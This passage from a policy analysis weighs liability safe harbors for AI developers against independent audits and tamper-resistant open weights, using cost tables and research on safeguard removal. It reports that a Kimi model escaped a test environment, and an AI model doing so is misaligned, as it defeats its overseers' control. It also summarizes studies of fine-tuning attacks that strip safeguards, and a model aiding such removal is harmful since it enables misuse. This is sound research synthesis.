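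New York's attorney general later accused TRUSTe of failures that did concern children. According to the law-firm note *Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG*, TRUSTe allegedly did not scan some members' websites for prohibited tracking during annual assessments. In other cases it allegedly found such tracking but did not tell the member, or accepted the member's assurance that the tracking was legal. TRUSTe settled and agreed to improve its scans and reports.

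The FTC first removed a certifier, Aristotle International, from the program in 2021, a step that Millar and Marshall (2021) called unprecedented. It had approved Aristotle in 2012. Early in 2021, FTC staff warned Aristotle that they were concerned about how it monitored its members and might withdraw the approval. Aristotle announced on June 1 that it was leaving the program, and the FTC removed it on August 4. Websites that had paid to join Aristotle's program could no longer receive favorable treatment through it. An FTC official blamed a "clear conflict of interest" in how such organizations get their money.

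These cases support the critics' prediction that conditions can weaken in use, since the rule required independent assessment throughout. They also show that regulators sometimes notice the weakening and can end the protection. They don't show how often members broke the privacy rules, or whether members behaved worse than other websites. And because this safe harbor mainly affects how regulators treat a company, it offers little evidence of what would happen if a certificate could defeat an injured person's lawsuit.

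### Audits in Illinois and in a federal draft

Illinois's 2026 audit law, SB 315, requires independent audits without giving developers any liability protection in return. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs.

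The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any important failures and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest and how they manage them. The lead auditor must sign the report. According to Brundage and colleagues, research on financial auditing has linked this requirement to better results. State officials can read the report, and the public receives a summary.

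Disclosure may discourage the worst conflicts, but developers will still choose and pay their auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. SB 315 also lets developers write most of the plans that auditors will check, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak plan. But a favorable audit does not block lawsuits, so a patient injured by an AI system could still argue that the plan itself was careless.

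In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, who later drafted the CLAIM Act, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private auditors and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It would receive their audit results and could suspend or revoke their licenses. Large developers of advanced models would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff.

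The federal auditors would assess whether a developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it. This is considerably better than checking compliance alone, because the auditors could challenge a weak plan. The center could also compare the results of different auditors and investigate one that never found anything wrong. But developers would still hire their own auditors, and reading reports is a weaker check than sending a second team to repeat the audit.

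Anthropic has proposed an arrangement closer to Gujarat's central fund. Its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would require developers to work with evaluators that have no financial interest in them. The government could fund the evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that none depended on a particular developer. Evaluators would publish their criticisms of a developer's risk report and say whether the developer had redacted too much. Although a developer wrote this proposal, its terms would weaken the industry's control over evaluators.

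### How much an audit can establish

A certificate means little unless people know how closely the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the developer. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors can examine | What they may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
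| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an interface, and some internal information | Differences between the documents and actual practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months or more | One or more systems in greater depth, internal records, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
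| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, with surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors have already reached level 1, for example when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with large investments.

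At level 1, auditors take most of what a developer tells them at face value. If a level 1 audit were enough for immunity, a court would rely largely on the developer's own statements, and an injured person could not test them. Even at level 2, auditors assume that the company isn't deceiving them. A legislature that wants a certificate to defeat a lawsuit therefore has good reason to require level 3, which might not yet be available. A level 1 or 2 audit could more reasonably serve as evidence for a jury to weigh, as it does under California's new law.

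An accurate audit of one model can also mislead people about the company, which may have a well-protected public product and an internal model with few safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and want certificates to lapse when an important assumption no longer holds, such as when the developer relaxes a filter. The Gujarat auditors had an easier job because a factory owner couldn't hide a second, dirtier plant the way a developer can hide a model on a server.

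At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, public funds or an industry-wide levy, but do not choose between them because there is little evidence on which works best. Their proposal includes much of what made the Gujarat experiment work, as the table shows.

| Program | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
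|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Independent colleges, which repeated 20 percent of readings |
| Children's privacy program | The website operator | The website operator | The FTC |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State officials, who can read the reports |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, from licensed auditors | The developer | The federal center, which receives the results |
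| Brundage and colleagues, level 3 | Not settled | Someone other than the developer | An oversight body, which can inspect the audit |

None of the AI proposals in the table assigns auditors at random or pays them for accuracy. Random assignment would be easy to add to the federal draft, because the center would already have a list of licensed auditors. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder, because the center would need a trustworthy second result to compare with the first.

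### Whether there are enough auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups have called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees. Specialists in biological weapons or in models that deceive their testers are even scarcer.

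Whether the present workforce of auditors is enough depends mostly on how deep the audits go. Suppose 15 developers each need two audits a year, and each audit occupies ten people for three months. That takes 75 full-time auditors, and re-checking one audit in five brings the total to 90. If each developer instead needs 40 people throughout the year, the total is 600. Roughly the present workforce could therefore carry out shallow audits of the leading developers, but not very deep ones. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the lower levels of audit.

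Better pay could also increase the supply of auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed, probably because it paid more than the usual price. AI companies compete for the same experts, so a public fund might have to pay a lot to attract them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. The delay before Illinois's first audits gives auditors some time to prepare, but if a legislature demands deep audits too soon, auditors may rush them.

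Auditors may also avoid the most dangerous models because they fear lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrow safe harbor for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against freeing both the auditor and the developer from liability for the same harm. That could happen if the developer's certificate were a complete defense. The patient in the clinic example could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness, so the auditor might be the only remaining defendant able to pay damages. If legislators also protected the auditor, the patient could sue only the criminal.

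A shortage of auditors is a reason to delay or limit mandatory audits, but also to limit the legal protection a certificate gives. If only shallow audits are available, a safe harbor would have to rely on them. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, would leave almost everybody worse off.

### Whether mandatory audits make a safe harbor unnecessary

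If legislators can require audits, they do not need to offer developers protection from lawsuits in return. Illinois required audits with the public support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Once every large developer must have an audit, immunity for passing one would reward companies for work the law already required. This is a strong objection to offering the largest developers a safe harbor based on a basic audit.

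Supporters can answer that mandatory audits are hard to enact. An earlier version of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, would have required annual independent audits, but the final version did not. Legislators also removed audit requirements from bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. According to the Assembly committee, California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits by July 2026. A voluntary safe harbor might be easier to pass than a mandate, although the history of SB 813 suggests that legislators may find the immunity harder to accept than the audits.

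Mandates also miss many developers. Illinois's law will rarely require a university or a startup that releases open-weight models to hire an auditor, because few of them have $500 million in revenue. A safe harbor could persuade some of these developers to seek an audit. But a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 or more, which is a lot for an organization that expects few lawsuits. A public fund that paid for audits might lead more of these developers to get audited than liability protection would.

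Legislators could combine the two approaches by requiring a basic audit of every large developer and offering some protection to those that pass a much deeper one. The protection would then encourage work beyond what the law requires. To avoid the problems in Gujarat, a public body would assign the auditors, a fund would pay them, and a second team would repeat some of their tests. If the protection were only a rebuttable presumption, a mistaken audit would do limited harm to victims. Governments can also offer rewards that don't limit injured people's claims. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI services for health care and defense only from developers that have passed an audit.

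Supporters may also argue that developers will be more open with auditors if nobody can use the findings against them in court. This is plausible, since a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep awkward documents from an auditor. But an injured person may need those findings. In the clinic example, an auditor might have recorded the warning that the company ignored, and the patient would be much worse off if the law kept that record secret. Giving auditors a legal right to see the documents, as Illinois and the federal draft do, is a better way to deal with reluctant developers.

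Brundage and colleagues think the case for a liability shield is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model and the developer could not plausibly have prevented it, even with the best available practices. A developer in that position should usually win a negligence suit anyway, so the shield would mainly save it the cost of a trial. An audit could help a judge recognize such cases early if the developer had neither chosen nor paid the auditor.

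## Whether a harbor weakens the incentive to make open weights tamper-resistant

An open-weight developer cannot recall the copies people download, so it has to build protection against misuse into the model itself. Making that protection tamper-resistant costs money, and most of the benefit goes to strangers whom a criminal might otherwise injure. Liability for those injuries gives the developer a reason to pay for the work. Critics argue that a safe harbor removes this reason if a developer can qualify without addressing tampering, as it could have under Illinois's SB 3444.

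Weil and Arnold (2025) made a general version of this argument in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California on AI. They warned that safe harbors based on transparency and outside verification would greatly reduce developers' incentive to take precautions that the law does not expressly require.

### How much safety work a developer will pay for

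A developer that considers only its legal costs will keep adding safety work as long as each addition reduces its expected liability by more than the work costs. That reduction equals the drop in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm and the share of it the developer expects to pay.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help a criminal cause $500 million in harm. Making the model tamper-resistant would cost $4 million and cut the chance of that harm from 3 percent to 1 percent, preventing an expected $10 million in harm. The work is therefore well worth doing for the public. If the developer expects to pay 60 percent of any losses, it does the work, because its expected liability falls by $6 million, which is more than the work costs.

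The table adds two steps. The developer first tests the model before release, which cuts the chance of harm from 5 percent to 3 percent. After making the model tamper-resistant, the developer could spend another year improving the safeguards. The last column assumes that passing the release test earns a complete defense.

| Step | Cost | Chance of harm | Saving under ordinary liability | Saving under the harbor |
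|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-time testing | $2 million | Falls from 5 to 3 percent | $6 million | $15 million |
| Tamper resistance | $4 million | Falls from 3 to 1 percent | $6 million | $0 |
| Another year of work | $5 million | Falls from 1 to 0.5 percent | $1.5 million | $0 |

Under ordinary liability, the developer takes the first two steps and sensibly skips the third. The harbor gives it a much stronger reason to test the model but no legal reason to do anything more. California's Senate Judiciary Committee similarly complained that SB 813 would set a ceiling. The problem is worse for open weights because the developer can't add the missing safeguards to copies that people already have.

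A harbor that offers less protection does less to weaken the incentive for tamper resistance. In this example, tamper resistance is worth its cost only if the developer expects to pay more than 40 percent of the losses. The shares below are invented.

| Legal rule | Share the developer expects to pay | Saving from tamper resistance | Does it do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 60 percent | $6 million | Yes |
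| Rebuttable presumption of due care | 50 percent | $5 million | Yes |
| Defense with an exception for gross negligence | 15 percent | $1.5 million | No |
| Complete defense | None | $0 | No |

The calculation probably understates the incentive under negligence law. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the harm happens. If courts considered tamper resistance part of reasonable care, the developer in the example would eliminate all $9 million of its expected liability by making its model tamper-resistant, not just $6 million.

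But a small developer can't lose more than it owns. A startup with $50 million in assets would save only about $600,000 by spending $4 million on tamper resistance, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough reason to spend it, even without a harbor.

### Who pays for a criminal's modified copy

The most important assumption in the example is that the developer expects to pay 60 percent of the losses. That may be far too high, because the victim would have to persuade a court to blame the developer for a crime that somebody else committed with a deliberately altered copy. If the developer expects to pay only 5 percent, tamper resistance saves it $500,000, so it won't spend $4 million on the work whether or not there is a harbor.

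Either figure is plausible under American law. Tampering is easy to foresee, which helps the victim's case, but a judge may decide that the developer owed the victim no duty, and the developer can argue that the criminal would otherwise have used another company's model.

Courts have more experience with machines whose safety features somebody removed. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker hurt his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that it knew about such changes. The court reasoned that a manufacturer does not have to design safety features that nobody can circumvent. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. A warning would not stop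 a criminal who wanted to remove the guard.

California law is more favorable to victims. Its model jury instruction on modified products excuses a manufacturer only if the modification was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. An AI developer could hardly claim that the removal of safeguards was unforeseeable. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

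These precedents may not decide an AI case, because software may not count as a product and the employers who altered the machines were not criminals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also treats responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

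Strict rules in a few states might not be enough to change what developers do. If half of the potential harm would occur in states where the developer expects to pay 60 percent, and half in states where it expects to pay 10 percent, it expects to pay 35 percent on average. Tamper resistance then saves the developer $3.5 million, slightly less than it costs.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the revised Product Liability Directive in Europe makes businesses that deploy modified models liable for defects. This helps people injured by a careless business, but such rules do little about misuse by people who aren't running a business.

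### Using a harbor to create the incentive

If courts would rarely hold developers liable for modified copies, a safe harbor that required tamper resistance could improve on existing law, but only if the protection is worth more to developers than tamper resistance costs them. A developer that expects to pay 5 percent of the losses has an expected liability of only $750,000 for the $500 million harm, so it won't spend $4 million on tamper resistance to avoid that liability.

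The harbor would therefore have to protect the developer from other lawsuits too. In an earlier example, a developer paid $4 million for certification and avoided $9 million a year in lawsuits. Suppose it releases one open-weight model a year, and the certifier also requires it to spend $4 million making the model tamper-resistant. The total cost is $8 million, so the developer still gains $1 million by joining.

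This could be a good bargain for the public, since the work prevents an expected $10 million in harm. But part of the $9 million would have gone to people with valid claims about other injuries. They would lose that compensation so that other people could be safer, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the injuries it no longer paid for.

Legislators could avoid much of this by making developers strictly liable for harm from altered copies unless they met a standard for tamper resistance. If that raised the expected share from 5 percent to 80 percent, the expected liability would be $12 million, and most developers would rather spend the $4 million. Some developers might stop releasing weights, especially if nobody could reliably meet the standard. The harsher default rules that Aguirre and Garcia and colleagues proposed carry the same risk.

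### What tamper resistance can achieve

Developers can try to protect a trained model by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or by suppressing what it has learned. So far this has not worked well. Casper and colleagues found that developers of such defenses often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that even the best defenses last only several hundred steps, or small adjustments to the weights, when other researchers attack them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this estimate and calls for more resistant methods.

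In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one attack produced a copy that complied with harmful requests and kept most of its general ability. One defense reduced the damage somewhat, but the defended model scored about 18 percent on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version, a drop few customers would accept. Most of the models were small, though early tests of two larger ones had similar results.

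A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered out documents containing terms associated with biological threats, up to about 9 percent of the training data. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on tests of that subject and about as well on unrelated tests. They withstood 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had.

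The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user included with a question. O'Brien and colleagues also doubted that 10,000 steps was enough, since a person who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They thought the main obstacle might be getting good training data. The dataset and tests used in the experiment had cost their creators over $200,000.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at other tasks. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, and the computing cost about $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to undo the filtering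 in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

Other work suggests that tamper resistance can be improved further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes small pieces of text from the training data rather than whole documents. In models of 1.8 billion parameters, this filtering was up to ten times as resistant to tampering as removing knowledge after training, and the advantage grew with model size.

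In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeated training steps that pushed the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning to restore the lost knowledge as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as much, so the method may work better at larger sizes. But even in the larger model, the attack took only about 2 million tokens, and the leading open-weight models are thousands of times larger than any they tested.

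Weak safeguards may still stop some people. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove them. But Tse and colleagues point out that one expert can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for others to download.

The hypothetical fall from 3 percent to 1 percent may therefore be optimistic. If tamper resistance costs $4 million, it benefits the public only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 0.8 percentage points. A developer that expects to pay 60 percent of the losses saves money only if the chance falls by more than 1.3 points. If the best available methods achieve less than 0.8 points, a careful developer could reasonably decline to use them, and the harbor would not discourage any worthwhile precaution.

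But partial measures can cost much less than $4 million. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is less than $1 million, not counting staff or the loss of useful knowledge. The same developer would then need a fall of only about 0.3 points. A harbor that removed the incentive for such measures could do harm even if developers still cannot achieve strong tamper resistance.

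### Why Moonshot removed hacking material from its model

Filtering may be harder for hacking than for biology, because knowledge that helps attackers also helps programmers and the people who defend networks. Moonshot tried it anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and trial-and-error training exercises but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

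Moonshot then measured how often several models could find and exploit real software flaws, and Constantin (2026) reported the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 percent |

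The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which is a real sacrifice for a company that competes on ability. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. A criminal could also use DeepSeek's open model, which scored higher. And the scores are for versions that nobody had tampered with, so they don't measure how well the cuts would survive further training.

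No safe harbor rewarded Moonshot for this work. According to AsiaOne, the company did not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what any existing model could do. It had other reasons to be cautious. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 attracted scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment. Liability was probably not the main motive, because an American victim might have trouble collecting damages from a Chinese company.

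Such motives change the earlier calculation. Suppose they make tamper resistance worth $3 million to a developer. If the developer also expects to pay 60 percent of the losses, liability adds $6 million, and it does the work for a total benefit of $9 million. Under a complete defense, the benefit is only $3 million and it doesn't do the work. If the other motives are worth $5 million, it does the work under either rule. A harbor therefore does the most damage among developers that care somewhat about reputation and regulators, but not enough to do the work for those reasons alone.

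Moonshot's example supports the claim that some developers will act without the threat of lawsuits. But a company that acts voluntarily also decides how much to do, and Moonshot released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor.

### Whether legislators could write the condition

A harbor can require tamper resistance only if somebody can measure it. Casper and colleagues report that researchers measure it differently, by training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and that no set of tests covers all the ways people can alter a model. As far as they knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published the results of hostile fine-tuning done before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards to do well on whatever evaluation they face. Tse and colleagues say that existing tests can make safeguards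 look more durable than they are.

Suppose a statute requires safeguards to survive 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. The developer tries 10,000 steps and fails to break them, but an outside team succeeds after 300. The model qualifies only if the law accepts the developer's own test. Even if the outside team had failed, someone else might still find a way to break the safeguards a month after release.

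Every model that Hossain and colleagues tested failed in some way, so a standard based on their tests would exclude all of them if the threshold were strict and could admit almost any if it were lenient. If nobody can qualify, victims keep their rights and the harbor does no harm, but developers have little reason to try unless they expect a breakthrough.

Legislators could instead base the condition on what an altered copy can do, or simply require an outside attack on the safeguards.

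| Condition | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards survive a set amount of tampering | More durable safeguards | No accepted test, and attackers keep improving |
| The model stays below a danger threshold after experts remove its safeguards | Leaving out dangerous abilities, or withholding the weights | The experts may miss some of what the model can do |
| An outside team attacks the safeguards, and the developer publishes the results | Finding and disclosing weaknesses | A model with poor results can still qualify |

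The danger threshold is the most workable basis for a condition at present, because it does not require anyone to prove that a safeguard will last. OpenAI took a similar approach when it tested gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a closed model. Under such a condition, a developer would gain by removing dangerous knowledge, but not by adding refusals that disappear after a little fine-tuning.

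A model that failed could still reach some users. Tse and colleagues describe Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.AI first had selected security companies evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A statute could protect the developer during such a release but withhold protection for the weights until the altered model passed.

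The experts' mistakes would matter less if passing the test created only a rebuttable presumption, because a victim could show that a better test was available or that the developer knew about an attack the experts missed.

### What happens to insurance when liability is removed

Insurers could encourage tamper resistance without a statutory test, because an insurer that has to pay for the harm has a reason to study the safeguards and charge less for better ones. In the original example, a policy covering all of the developer's liability would have an expected payout of $9 million without tamper resistance and $3 million with it. The developer could therefore get a discount of up to $6 million for $4 million of work.

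Weil and Arnold argue that the price of insurance tracks a model's risk only if the developer is liable for the harm. If a safe harbor removes that liability, a policy costs the insurer little however dangerous the model is. Requiring every developer to buy insurance would not solve the problem, because developers would be insured against damages they would not owe. The same problem arises if existing law already shields developers from liability. At a 5 percent share, the discount would be at most $500,000.

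However, liability alone may not lead insurers to set accurate prices. Weil and Arnold acknowledge that some AI risks are difficult to model. Insurers have no long record of disasters involving altered models, and they would have to rely on the same unsettled tests as legislators. If an insurer believed that tamper resistance lowered the chance of harm only from 3 percent to 2.5 percent, it would offer a discount of at most $1.5 million, and the developer would not do the work.

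A harbor with exceptions would still leave insurers a risk to price, but it might be the wrong risk. If a developer is liable only when it loses its certificate, its insurer will care most about whether it keeps the certificate. That encourages the developer to make its weights tamper-resistant if the certifier checks for this, but otherwise it just encourages careful paperwork.

The Price-Anderson Act limits the nuclear industry's liability but still requires reactor owners to carry insurance. A harbor for AI could similarly require a policy that paid people injured by altered copies of a model, whoever was at fault, up to a fixed limit. With a limit of $100 million, tamper resistance would reduce the expected payout by $2 million, half of its $4 million cost in the example. The limit would have to exceed $200 million before a premium discount could cover that cost.
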